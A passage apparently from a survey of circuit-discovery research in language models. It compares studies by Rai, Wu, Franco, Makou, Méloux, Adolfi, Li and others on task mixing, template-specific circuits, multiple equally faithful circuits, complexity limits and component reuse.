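| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit is mostly a combination of the two single-task circuits. Of its edges, 28% appear in both, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither.

An invented example shows how averaging produces this. Suppose addition uses edges A and B, boxes use C and D, and both make slight use of E:

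| Edge | Score on addition | Score on boxes | Average, half of each | Average, 90% addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| E | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If the search keeps four edges, it selects A, B, C and D on the even mixture. This circuit works on both tasks, but it contains two mechanisms that never operate together. With 90% addition prompts, the search keeps A, B, D and E and drops C, the most important edge for boxes. The search can therefore miss a mechanism that few prompts use. In practice, a modest share of the prompts can be enough to preserve it. When Rai and colleagues mixed IOI prompts with repeated sequences of names in GPT-2 small, the circuit found with 30% IOI prompts was 88% as faithful as one found on IOI alone.

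Merging is common but doesn't always happen. With EAP-IG, Rai and colleagues tried ten combinations of model and task pair, and every half-and-half circuit scored at least 0.46 on both of its tasks. But with plain EAP, the mixed circuit for addition and boxes scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on boxes. The size limit also makes merging easy, because 5% of the edges in a model like Llama is tens of thousands, which is plenty for two mechanisms.

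### Variants of a single task

Researchers routinely pool different wordings of one task, so Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks. The variants differ in the number of names or objects, the sentence structure, or the vocabulary, for example using "Person X" and "Person Y" instead of names. They used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each variant, then tested it on other variants that differed in only one respect.

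Here, a circuit transfers to a new variant unless it scores lower there than that variant's own circuit, by more than the random choice of test prompts could explain. The counts below combine results from GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, though not every model could do every task.

| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
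| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Box questions make up 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe one task in two models. One set of variants lists eight objects and changes only which one the question asks about. In Qwen, the circuit found on questions about the first object scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth, while the circuit found on the eighth-object questions themselves scored 0.93. The paper's text also gives 0.93 as the first-object circuit's score on its own prompts, but its full results give 0.80. Circuits also overlapped less when their objects were further apart in the list, from 0.60–0.76 for neighbouring positions to 0.41 for the first and eighth.

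A transfer that works in only one direction could mean that one mechanism contains the other, or that the two partly overlap. Rai and colleagues treat only the seven pairs that fail in both directions as strong evidence of different mechanisms. Three of the seven, one in each of the three models, come from changing names to letters in IOI. In GPT-2 small, the name circuit scored 0.56 on letter prompts, compared with 0.83 for the letter circuit. On name prompts, the letter circuit scored 0.60, compared with 0.73 for the name circuit.

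Some of the other pairs are less convincing because the rule fails a circuit for scoring lower, not for scoring further from 1. In Qwen, the eighth-object circuit scored 0.96 on questions about the third object. This counts as a failure because the third-object circuit scored 1.08, although 0.96 is closer to 1. The rule also counts overshooting as a success. Qwen's circuit for eight-object lists passes on two-object lists with a score of 1.98, about twice the model's own effect. A rule based on distance from 1 would probably change some failures to passes, and vice versa.

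Edge overlap is a weak predictor of which circuits transfer. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for one way and 0.45 for neither. Even two circuits found on separate halves of the same variant overlapped by only 0.58.

### Grouping prompts before the search

To keep different mechanisms apart, Rai and colleagues propose data-driven circuit discovery, which sorts the prompts before it averages their scores. Their version works as follows:

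1. Score every edge on each prompt separately, using EAP-IG.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score, ignoring signs.
3. Compress each prompt's set of edges into 20 numbers, and use a standard clustering algorithm to group prompts whose numbers are similar.
4. Run the usual circuit search on each group.

The algorithm groups prompts without using labels for their task or variant. On mixtures of different tasks, it sorted the prompts into seven groups for GPT-2 small, seven for Qwen and eleven for Llama, and every group contained prompts from only one task.

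The algorithm needed more help with variants of one task. Its automatic rule for choosing the number of groups typically chose ten when there were only two or three variants, so Rai and colleagues supplied the right number. The algorithm then separated the variants, though not perfectly, in all seven pairs where neither circuit transferred. But the resulting circuits clearly worked on different variants in only four of those pairs, compared with two when the researchers split the prompts at random. For the other 129 pairs, the circuits were not consistently more distinct than those from random splits.

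The method also separates prompts that one circuit could handle. In Llama, one group consisted almost entirely of the simplest repeated sequences, even though the circuit for each of the three kinds of sequence also worked on the other two. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the groups as hypotheses about mechanisms, which still need testing.

### Separate circuits for different templates

Wu and colleagues draw a more pessimistic conclusion from circuits for single prompts. For each task, they took 1,000 prompts from different templates, found a circuit for each prompt with CEAP, and measured how much the circuits overlapped. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group shared many edges, but circuits from different groups shared almost none.

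The circuits depended on the template in all three tasks tested, in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. The pattern was less clear for the greater-than task, where the templates differ in the tens digit of the starting year rather than in wording. For the digits 1 to 9, the circuits changed gradually instead of forming separate groups.

Wu and colleagues argue that since people can express a task in countless templates, researchers may never find a circuit that covers all of them. An edit to a circuit found on some templates could then have unpredictable effects on others. The conference version of their abstract calls a comprehensive task circuit "impossible", while the full paper's version says that finding one "may be challenging". The weaker claim is better supported, because a small number of circuits could cover many templates. The agreement templates in GPT-2 small produced only two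 groups.

Low overlap between two circuits' edges doesn't show that the circuits work differently. Makou and colleagues found that changing only how common the tokens were, while keeping the format fixed, produced different circuits that still worked on one another's prompts. A transfer test like Rai and colleagues' is therefore more informative than a comparison of edges.

In one test, Wu and colleagues took a circuit found on "The senators like to watch television shows and" and applied it to "The teachers the parent", which should continue with a singular verb, as in "The teachers the parent likes". The full model gave the right verb form 12 percentage points more probability than the wrong one, but the circuit gave the wrong form 22 points more than the right one.

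Wu and colleagues interpret this as the circuit pushing the answer in the opposite direction from the one intended. A simpler possibility is that the circuit has no effect. Everything outside it carries signals from the corrupted prompt, "The teachers the parents", which calls for a plural verb, so the model would favour the wrong form even if the circuit did nothing. Wu and colleagues don't report how strongly the model favours that form on the corrupted prompt, so the example shows that the circuit failed to transfer, but not that it worked backwards.

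### Models trained to have fewer connections

If ordinary models use different circuits for different templates, training could perhaps encourage them to use the same one. Wu and colleagues tested this on weight-sparse transformers, which Leo Gao and colleagues introduced in 2025. Training forces most of these models' weights to be zero, which makes the circuits for a task smaller. They may be smaller because the model has merged its circuits for different templates.

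Wu and colleagues used two Python tasks. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the other, it has to predict what follows "else" or "elif". They measured the average overlap between circuits for different templates. Each circuit contained about 5% of the edges.

| Model | Overlap, quotation marks | Overlap, else/elif |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.37 | 0.39 |
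| Sparse, 14.8 million non-zero weights | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Sparse, 3.7 million | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Sparse, 0.9 million | 0.34 | 0.45 |

The model with 3.7 million non-zero weights out of 110 million is the fairest comparison because its prediction error is closest to the ordinary model's. Its circuits overlapped no more than the ordinary model's did. Among the sparse models, overlap rose as the number of non-zero weights fell, but the overlap between circuits for the two different tasks rose too. A model with very few non-zero weights may have to use the same ones for many purposes.

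These results give no sign that sparse training solves the problem. But they don't rule it out, because they again measure which edges the circuits share, not whether a circuit for one template works on another.

### The same heads with different signals

The comparisons so far concern which parts of the model a circuit contains, but two prompts can use the same heads while sending different information through them. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) developed a method called ACC++ to trace this information.

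ACC++ explains why a head attends from one position, d, to another, s. The head's score for this pair, before conversion into an attention weight, is

score(d, s) = Σ σₖ · (x_d · uₖ) · (vₖ · x_s), summed over k

Here x_d and x_s are the residual streams at the two positions. A standard matrix decomposition of the head's query and key weights gives pairs of directions uₖ and vₖ, each pair with strength σₖ. The head attends strongly when the stream at d points along some uₖ and the stream at s points along the matching vₖ.

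Each stream is a sum, so the method can split it into signals, each of which is what one earlier component wrote along one direction. It estimates how much each signal contributes to the attention weight, then removes signals, largest contribution first, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals become the circuit's edges. The method then repeats this for any attention head that wrote a removed signal.

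ACC++ needs only one run of the model and no corrupted prompt, so researchers can trace every prompt separately. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the circuits have 154 edges on average. The method doesn't trace what caused an MLP block to send a signal, so some routes end at MLP blocks.

Franco and colleagues traced IOI prompts with 15 wordings and both orders of the names. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clusters, one for each order, and wording made no clear difference. Pythia-160M showed almost the opposite, with many small clusters that followed the wording. Makou and colleagues call these clusters "prompt families".

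In GPT-2 small, the two clusters use many of the same signals, but one of the name-mover heads receives very different signals in each. In the prompt "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that Franco and colleagues describe as "second item in a parallel pair". An S-inhibition head writes a matching signal at "to", so the name mover attends to "Kelly" and copies it. When the indirect object comes first, this signal would pick out the wrong name, and the model relies on more general cues about sentence structure.

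A language model wrote the descriptions of these signals, so they are only suggestive. In GPT-2 small, 63% of the signals had a description that fitted the signal's strongest examples significantly better than it fitted random text.

Rai and colleagues independently found an effect of name order when they searched for IOI circuits in GPT-2 small by patching edges exactly. The circuit found on subject-first prompts scored 0.93 on prompts with the indirect object first. The circuit found on indirect-object-first prompts scored only 0.54 on subject-first prompts, compared with 0.94 for those prompts' own circuit. This asymmetry would be expected if subject-first prompts need extra heads to mark the second name.

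Franco and colleagues describe the two clusters as distinct mechanisms, but the evidence also fits a single mechanism with two settings. The more important signal from the S-inhibition heads is the position of the repeated name, which changes with the order of the names. One algorithm could therefore send "avoid the first name" on some prompts and "avoid the second name" on others, and ACC++ would record different signals.

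Results for translated prompts are similar. In mGPT, a multilingual model, Franco and colleagues compared the circuits for IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. The model used many of the same components in every language, but often with different signals. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, although four languages give only six pairs to compare.

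### One circuit, several, or none

These researchers agree that a single circuit averaged over a task can mislead, but they disagree about what to look for instead. Franco and colleagues trace a circuit for each prompt, cluster the circuits, and represent each cluster by the circuit most similar to the rest. This keeps information that averaging would lose. But a circuit for one prompt may not explain much beyond that prompt, and even its score there can be unreliable, because a small circuit can match the model's output on one prompt by coincidence. Wu and colleagues found one agreement prompt on which a circuit of 31 edges came within 0.27 of perfect faithfulness, while larger circuits missed by as much as 80.

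Rai and colleagues want one circuit per mechanism, grouping prompts by the model's behaviour rather than by the researcher's definition of the task. They don't yet have a reliable way to choose the number of groups or assign a new prompt to one. Someone also has to work out what the prompts in a group have in common.

Wu and colleagues suggest redefining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. That would be easier to measure than a task defined by humans, but it risks making the explanation circular, because a circuit would cover its task by definition. To make a testable claim, a researcher would have to say in advance which new prompts belong to the task, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to do this.

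Rai and colleagues' tables give some reason for optimism about broader circuits, because they show that a circuit found on one format can work well on many others. In Llama, the circuit they found on seven-object lists scored between 0.94 and 1.07 on every length from two to eight. A circuit found on questions about the seventh object scored between 0.95 and 1.17 on all eight positions. Both results come from one task with simple, regular prompts.

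A circuit that works on several formats doesn't show that the model uses one mechanism for all of them, since the mixed circuit for addition and boxes also worked on both of its tasks. A failed transfer doesn't prove that there are two mechanisms either, because the search may have left out edges that matter only slightly on one format but much more on another. A better test would be to remove the edges that seem to matter for only one format. If the model then fails on that format but still works normally on the others, that is much stronger evidence for separate mechanisms.

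## Different circuits that do the same job

Two circuits can have different edges and still do the same job, because a network may contain more than one way to produce an output. The simplest case is an OR gate, a unit that is on whenever at least one of its inputs is on. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which a network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. The output always equals X, and either node alone would be enough to produce it.

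Three circuits reproduce this network perfectly when everything outside the circuit is set to 0: A alone, B alone, and both together. A step-by-step search such as ACDC keeps whichever node it tests last. If it tests A first, cutting A changes nothing because B still carries the signal, so the search removes A. Cutting B would then change the output, so the search keeps B. If it tests B first, it keeps A instead.

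Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because A alone and B alone are the same size. Swapping them leaves the network unchanged, so no rule that treats the two nodes alike can choose between them. Each additional two-input OR gate doubles the number of smallest circuits, so a mechanism with ten separate gates has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them, all equally faithful.

A further experiment settles which circuit is right in this example. If a researcher forces A to be 1, the network outputs 1 even when X is 0, but the circuit with only B wrongly predicts 0. The circuit with only A fails similarly when the researcher forces B to be 1. Only the circuit with both nodes predicts every result. Wang and colleagues' completeness test also rejects the one-node circuits. Extra interventions can only reduce the number of circuits that fit perfectly, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions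 will distinguish the candidates.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe circuits as combinations of three gates. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs any one of them, and an ADDER gate sums their separate contributions. For gates with two inputs, each worth 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, the two directions of activation patching give these results:

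| Gate | Output on the clean prompt | After corrupting one input (noising) | After restoring one input in a corrupted run (denoising) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ADDER | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A fully corrupted run outputs 0, so denoising misses only the AND gate and noising misses only the OR gate. Most search methods use noising, so they have trouble with OR gates. EAP misses both inputs of an OR gate because it scores each edge while the other edge is intact. ACDC and Edge Pruning usually keep one input because it becomes essential once the other input is removed.

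Chen and colleagues propose running both a noising search and a denoising search, then comparing the two circuits. Edges that only the noising search finds belong to AND gates, edges that only the denoising search finds belong to OR gates, and edges that both find belong to ADDER gates. This works only if the two searches are equally strict. If the noising search keeps more edges, it will include some weak ADDER edges that the denoising search drops, and these will look like parts of AND gates. In the language models they studied, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function, while AND gates joined paths with different functions that were all necessary.

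Some backup heads, such as those that take over from the name movers in GPT-2 small, may not fit this scheme. Researchers call this compensation the Hydra effect, and Makou and colleagues cite it as one reason a model can do without many individual edges. Both inputs of an OR gate are active in a normal run, but a backup head may be almost inactive until the main head fails. Denoising would then miss it too, because the restored signal comes from a clean run, in which the head is almost inactive. To find such a head, researchers have to remove the main heads before testing the others, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of heads.

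### Every circuit in a tiny network

In a small enough network, researchers can avoid the search problem by testing every possible circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) with networks trained on logic functions such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each. Its 18 connections have 262,144 possible subsets.

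They looked for explanations in two ways. In the first, they ran each circuit as a separate network and kept those that gave the right answer on all the validation data. They then tried to interpret every neuron in these circuits as a logic gate by dividing its activations into "0" and "1" consistently with the neurons feeding into it. They found 85 circuits without errors and an average of 536 interpretations for each, or 45,543 interpretations in total.

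In the second, Méloux and colleagues started from an algorithm, such as "compute *A or B*, compute *not both*, and check that both are true", and looked for neurons that could hold the intermediate results. To test a candidate neuron, they patched in its activation from another input, replaced the matching intermediate result in the algorithm with its value for that input, and checked whether the network and the algorithm gave the same output. An alignment, or matching of intermediate results to neurons, was perfect if the outputs agreed for every pair of inputs. They tried only two algorithms on this network and found perfect alignments for both, 159 in all.

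Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of alignments from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment. Networks trained on several logic functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the reason networks have so many.

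These totals exaggerate how many different algorithms the networks could be running. For a second XOR network, the paper lists every alignment it found, and 4 of 56 candidate formulas fitted. One is "(A or B) and not (A and B)". Another is "not ((A and B) or not (A or B))", which is the same formula rewritten, and its alignments use the same neurons with 0 and 1 swapped. The other two are also rewritings of each other and only add a redundant step to the first pair. In this network, the algorithm's location is more ambiguous than the algorithm itself, because either of two neurons can supply "A or B".

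Many of the circuit interpretations come from forcing graded signals into two categories. A neuron that responds to how many of its two inputs are 1 has three activation levels. It looks like an OR gate if the researcher groups the middle level with the level for two 1s, and like an AND gate if the researcher groups it with the level for none. In the second XOR network, this kind of choice gives each first-layer neuron in one circuit two different labels.

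The 85 circuits don't depend on such labels, although some may be copies of others with unnecessary connections added. Méloux and colleagues still found more than one explanation when they preferred the sparsest circuits. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Each of these can be joined to all the earlier layers to make a valid circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least 3,209.

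### Limits on any search

Testing every possible circuit in a language model is impossible. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so the number of subsets of edges has 9,781 digits. Searches therefore have to take shortcuts. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) prove limits on what a shortcut can guarantee. Their proofs concern MLP networks in which each node is a single neuron.

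One problem is to find a circuit of at most a given size that produces the same output as the network on one given input, with everything else removed. This problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed circuit is easy, but no known method finds one quickly in every network, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Finding a circuit that matches the network on every possible input is harder, since even checking a proposed circuit means ruling out a mismatch on any input. Counting the valid circuits is also intractable, so researchers can't generally measure how ambiguous an explanation is. The difficulty remains even if the network is shallow or researchers accept a circuit that is only guaranteed to be close to the smallest.

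An easier goal is a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron known to be essential. One way to find such a circuit is to delete neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. That neuron is essential to the remaining circuit, but any of the others may be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits and unlikely to find truly minimal ones. This would help explain why ACDC's circuits contain unnecessary parts and change with its settings.

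When many circuits are valid, a researcher might look for a set of neurons whose removal breaks them all. Adolfi and colleagues call such a set a "necessary" circuit. It must include at least one neuron from every valid circuit, so in the OR example it must contain both A and B. Finding a small set like this is intractable too. Checking a chosen group of neurons for redundancy is more practical, because the computation required grows exponentially with the size of the group, not the size of the model. A group of 10 has 1,024 subsets, while a group of 26, the number of heads in the published IOI circuit, has about 67 million.

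The proofs mean that a fast search can't be relied on to find the smallest circuit in every model, so two searches can return different circuits just because they stopped in different places. These are worst-case results, and trained language models may have regularities that make the search easier. The proofs don't show that a fast search will do badly on any particular model, or that larger models contain more valid circuits.

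### Random networks as a control

A search can also produce a convincing explanation when there is nothing to explain. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number, and so found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs.

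*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends repeating an analysis on copies of the model with random weights. If T is the score on the trained model and B is the number of random copies, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least T) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper applies this test to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a model's internal signals. Probes on the language model BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing at every layer. But they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomized copies of BERT. Probes for parts of speech did better on BERT than on the randomized copies only in the middle layers. A randomized network still passes on information about which words it received, and a probe can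 learn to use that.

The paper didn't run the test on circuits, and the evidence from other studies is limited. In Conmy and colleagues' test on "reset" networks, two of ACDC's rivals still found high-scoring subgraphs. Méloux and colleagues found several explanations in untrained networks, but those networks happened to compute a logic function, so the explanations weren't false discoveries like the salmon's emotions. They show only that an untrained network can have several explanations.

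Testing a method on a randomised network can reveal whether it finds circuits everywhere, but it can't help researchers choose between valid circuits. In the OR example, both A and B carry the signal in the real network, and neither would be expected to carry it after randomisation.

### Seventy-five circuits for copying a word

Makou and colleagues looked for this kind of ambiguity in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distractors and then the first five words again. The model should continue with the target. In the corrupted version, random words replace the five repeated words.

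The researchers varied only how common the words were in Pythia's training data. They used four frequency bands, with words matched for length, and a control condition that sampled words in proportion to their natural frequency. For each of five models, they ran ACDC on three fresh sets of prompts per condition, using the same pruning threshold throughout each model. This produced 75 circuits.

The circuits seem to specialise when compared by their edges. In every model, two circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands, and the difference was statistically reliable. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, only 15% of the edges selected in at least one run appeared in all five conditions.

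Makou and colleagues tested whether the remaining edges were adapted to particular words. They started with the strict core, the edges found in all five conditions, then added the edges found in only one condition and measured how much accuracy improved on that condition and on the others.

| Model | Edge overlap, same band | Edge overlap, different bands | Accuracy gain, own condition | Accuracy gain, other conditions |
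|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 points | 28.2 points |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 points | 43.4 points |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 points | 48.5 points |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 points | 73.3 points |

Edges that appear specific to rare words help almost as much with common ones. The same number of random edges added only 1 to 3 points. Only about 1% of the condition-specific edges appeared in all three runs, so most of them seem to depend on which prompts the search used. Makou and colleagues call this pattern "phantom specialization".

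The strict core alone reached 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. A looser core, made of edges found in at least three of the five conditions, closed at least 99% of the gap to the full circuit in every model above 70 million parameters. Each search seems to find most of a common circuit but miss a few edges, which differ from search to search.

The transfer between bands wasn't perfect. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, while circuits found on common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the edges in the common-word circuits. In a second experiment, on subject–verb agreement, circuits again transferred well and the looser core again recovered nearly all of the accuracy. But the rare-word circuits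 weren't consistently larger, and in four of the five models the common-word circuits transferred better than the rare-word ones.

Circuits also keep a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points on their own condition. Makou and colleagues regard it as a side effect of using corrupted signals, because it disappeared with zeros and wasn't statistically significant with averages. That argument is weak for the larger models, so some real specialisation is still possible. With zeros, the circuits of the three largest models barely worked, which left little room for an advantage. With averages, the advantage in those models was larger, at about 5 to 7 points, though too noisy to be significant.

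Another of their tests moved the residual stream at the last position from one prompt to another. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the transplanted stream at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. But the test worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M, where the stream probably already contains the answer. The result therefore provides little evidence of how the model found that answer.

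### Could these tests detect a real difference?

Failing to find specialisation means little if the method can't detect it. To test the method, Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a token from the prompt, and after the other, it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, removing most of the attention heads damaged only copying, and removing most of the MLP blocks damaged only the memorised answers, which confirmed that the models used different parts for the two rules.

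The researchers then ran the same circuit search and transfer tests on these six models. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect two clearly separate mechanisms. The control is weaker evidence that it can detect partial differences, because the researchers selected models in which the separation was clean.

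Removing any of the 75 copying circuits from its model reduced accuracy to less than 0.5%, whereas the model in the OR example would still work after losing a one-node circuit. If a model contained a second, completely separate copying circuit, it should have continued to work. This suggests that the alternative circuits share a set of edges that the model can't do without, and differ only in the edges around that set. Makou and colleagues say their results don't establish whether the models contain several independent pathways, and that researchers would have to ablate multiple circuits together to find out.

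### How extra edges inflate a score

These differences between circuits are easy to miss if the test keeps more edges than the search selected. An edge-level test restores clean signals only on the selected edges, while a source-level test restores them on all of a node's outgoing edges if the circuit includes any of them. For example, if a head sends its output to 200 later components and the search selected one of these connections, the source-level test restores all 200.

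In Pythia-1.4B, the strict core's accuracy rose from 12% at the edge level to about 97% at the source level, an increase of 85 percentage points. In Pythia-70M, the increase was 22 points. The strict core looks almost complete at the source level, even though the edge-level result shows that it omits most of what the model needs. The 85-point increase is an extreme case because the strict core is much smaller than any of the circuits it came from.

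Many published tests, including the one Wang and colleagues used for the IOI circuit, have the same weakness because they preserve whole heads or nodes. The extra edges can also lower the score, as they did for the IOI circuit in Miller and colleagues' tests with average signals. A source-level score is therefore an unreliable measure of the selected edges, and the direction of the error depends on the circuit and the ablation.

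### The conflicting result from GPT-2

Mahale's study of GPT-2 small seems to contradict the idea that different circuits do the same job, because pairs of IOI circuits were right and wrong on the same prompts only 60% of the time, with a kappa close to zero. The two studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
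| Task | Copying a random word | Indirect objects |
| What varied | Word frequency and the sample of prompts | Seven settings of the analysis |
| Search method | ACDC | EAP and related methods |
| Circuit size | Similar within each model | 10 to 10,000 edges |
| Main comparison | Accuracy on other conditions | Right and wrong answers on the same prompts |

The most important difference is probably that Makou and colleagues kept the ablation and the search objective fixed, while Mahale changed both. In the work by Makou and colleagues, all the circuits for a model therefore had to do the same job. Because the ablation partly defines the task, Mahale's searches targeted circuits with different functions.

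Many of Mahale's circuits also barely worked, and the search method may have contributed. When Makou and colleagues used EAP-IG to find copying circuits of the same size as ACDC's, the accuracy was between 2% and 24%, compared with 42% to 96% for ACDC. They suggest that ranking edges separately can select pieces that don't connect into a working circuit. However, EAP-IG does much better on IOI in GPT-2 small, so this may not explain Mahale's result.

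The way each study measured agreement also matters. Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of individual prompts in the models above 70 million parameters, compared with Mahale's 60%, but this agreement may be little better than chance. Two circuits that are each right 88% of the time would agree on 0.88² + 0.12² = 79% of prompts even if their mistakes were unrelated. For circuits that are right 96% of the time, the figure is 92%. The 88% and 96% are the average accuracies of the ACDC circuits for Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-410M, which had the lowest and highest accuracy of the four models. Kappa could therefore be close to zero here as well. High accuracy on each other's prompts shows that the circuits can all do the task, but not that they do it in the same way.

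A low kappa doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ either. Accurate circuits make few mistakes, and these may occur on prompts where the competing answers have nearly equal logits, so a slight disturbance can change the result. Comparing the logit difference on each prompt would be better, because it also shows whether the same prompts are easy or hard for the circuits.

To compare IOI circuits in GPT-2 small fairly, a researcher would collect circuits found under many different settings and keep only those that work well and are similar in size. The researcher would then run them all on the same prompts with the same ablation, and compare their logit differences with one another and with the full model's. Repeating the search while changing only the prompts, then only the ablation, then only the search objective, would show which of these choices causes any disagreement. If the circuits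 agree closely after the poor ones are removed, most of the conflict came from comparing circuits that didn't work or did different jobs.

Even if two circuits produced the same outputs, this would not show whether the model contains alternative routes. To test that, a researcher could remove from the full model the edges found only in the first circuit and those found only in the second, first separately and then together. If each removal alone does little but removing both sets destroys the behaviour, the circuits contain alternative routes, as in the OR gate. If each removal alone does serious damage, the model uses both sets of edges, and each circuit is missing part of the mechanism. If removing both sets together does nothing, the edges that differ are probably unnecessary.

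## Six tasks that share most of their components

Makou and colleagues found different circuits for the same task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found that circuits for unrelated tasks can consist mostly of the same components. They conclude that attention heads and MLP blocks are too coarse to isolate what a model does for one task, and that single neurons are too fine to describe the task as a whole.

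Li and Subramani studied six tasks, which were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easier and a harder set of school science questions. The five models, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, have 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each task and model, they searched for two kinds of circuit. In the first, the nodes are "components", meaning attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and each model has 234 to 1,188 of them. In the second, the nodes are the neurons inside the MLP blocks, and each model has 229,376 to 350,208 of them.

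### Reuse, necessity and the specificity gap

The search scores every node on each of 1,000 prompts separately and keeps the top 10% for that prompt. The task's circuit, S, consists of the nodes that the search keeps on at least half of the prompts. Reuse measures consistency, as the share of each prompt's own circuit Cᵢ that belongs to the task's circuit:

reuse = |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|, averaged over all prompts i

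Necessity measures how much the task depends on the circuit. It compares removing the circuit with removing a random set of other nodes, matched in number and type:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy

The specificity gap for a task A measures whether A depends on its own circuit more than on the circuits for the other five tasks:

gap = (drop on A without A's circuit) − (average drop on A without another task's circuit)

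Suppose a model gets every addition problem right. Its accuracy falls to 80% without a random set of nodes and to 30% without the addition circuit, so necessity is 0.5. If accuracy falls to 35% on average without one of the other tasks' circuits, then removing such a circuit hurts addition almost as much as removing the addition circuit does. The drops are 65 and 70 points, a gap of only 5.

Li and Subramani removed nodes by setting their signals to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts. They did not run the circuits alone, so these tests can't show whether a circuit is enough to do its task. They scored the nodes with EAP-IG and with relevance patching (RelP). Like EAP-IG, RelP multiplies the change in a signal by a gradient, but it computes the gradient through a simplified version of the model that holds values such as the attention weights constant.

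| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Average specificity gap | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Component circuits are consistent across prompts, but with EAP-IG, removing another task's circuit harms performance on a task about as much as removing that task's own circuit. Neuron circuits are much more task-specific, but few of their neurons recur across prompts. Replacing signals with averages instead of zeros gave similar results. With EAP-IG, the gap in harm between removing a task's own circuit and removing another task's was 1.6 points for components and 36.1 for neurons.

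### Circuits made mostly of MLP blocks

The EAP-IG component circuits for different tasks have an average pairwise Jaccard overlap of 0.56. Two circuits of the same size with this overlap share about 72% of their components.

Much of this overlap comes from the MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 26 of these blocks, and they make up nearly all of the 24 components the search keeps on each prompt. Two circuits that each contain 24 of the same 26 blocks must share at least 22, whatever the tasks are. The sizes of the shared parts imply an average overlap of about 0.8 in the two Gemma models and 0.35 to 0.43 in the other three.

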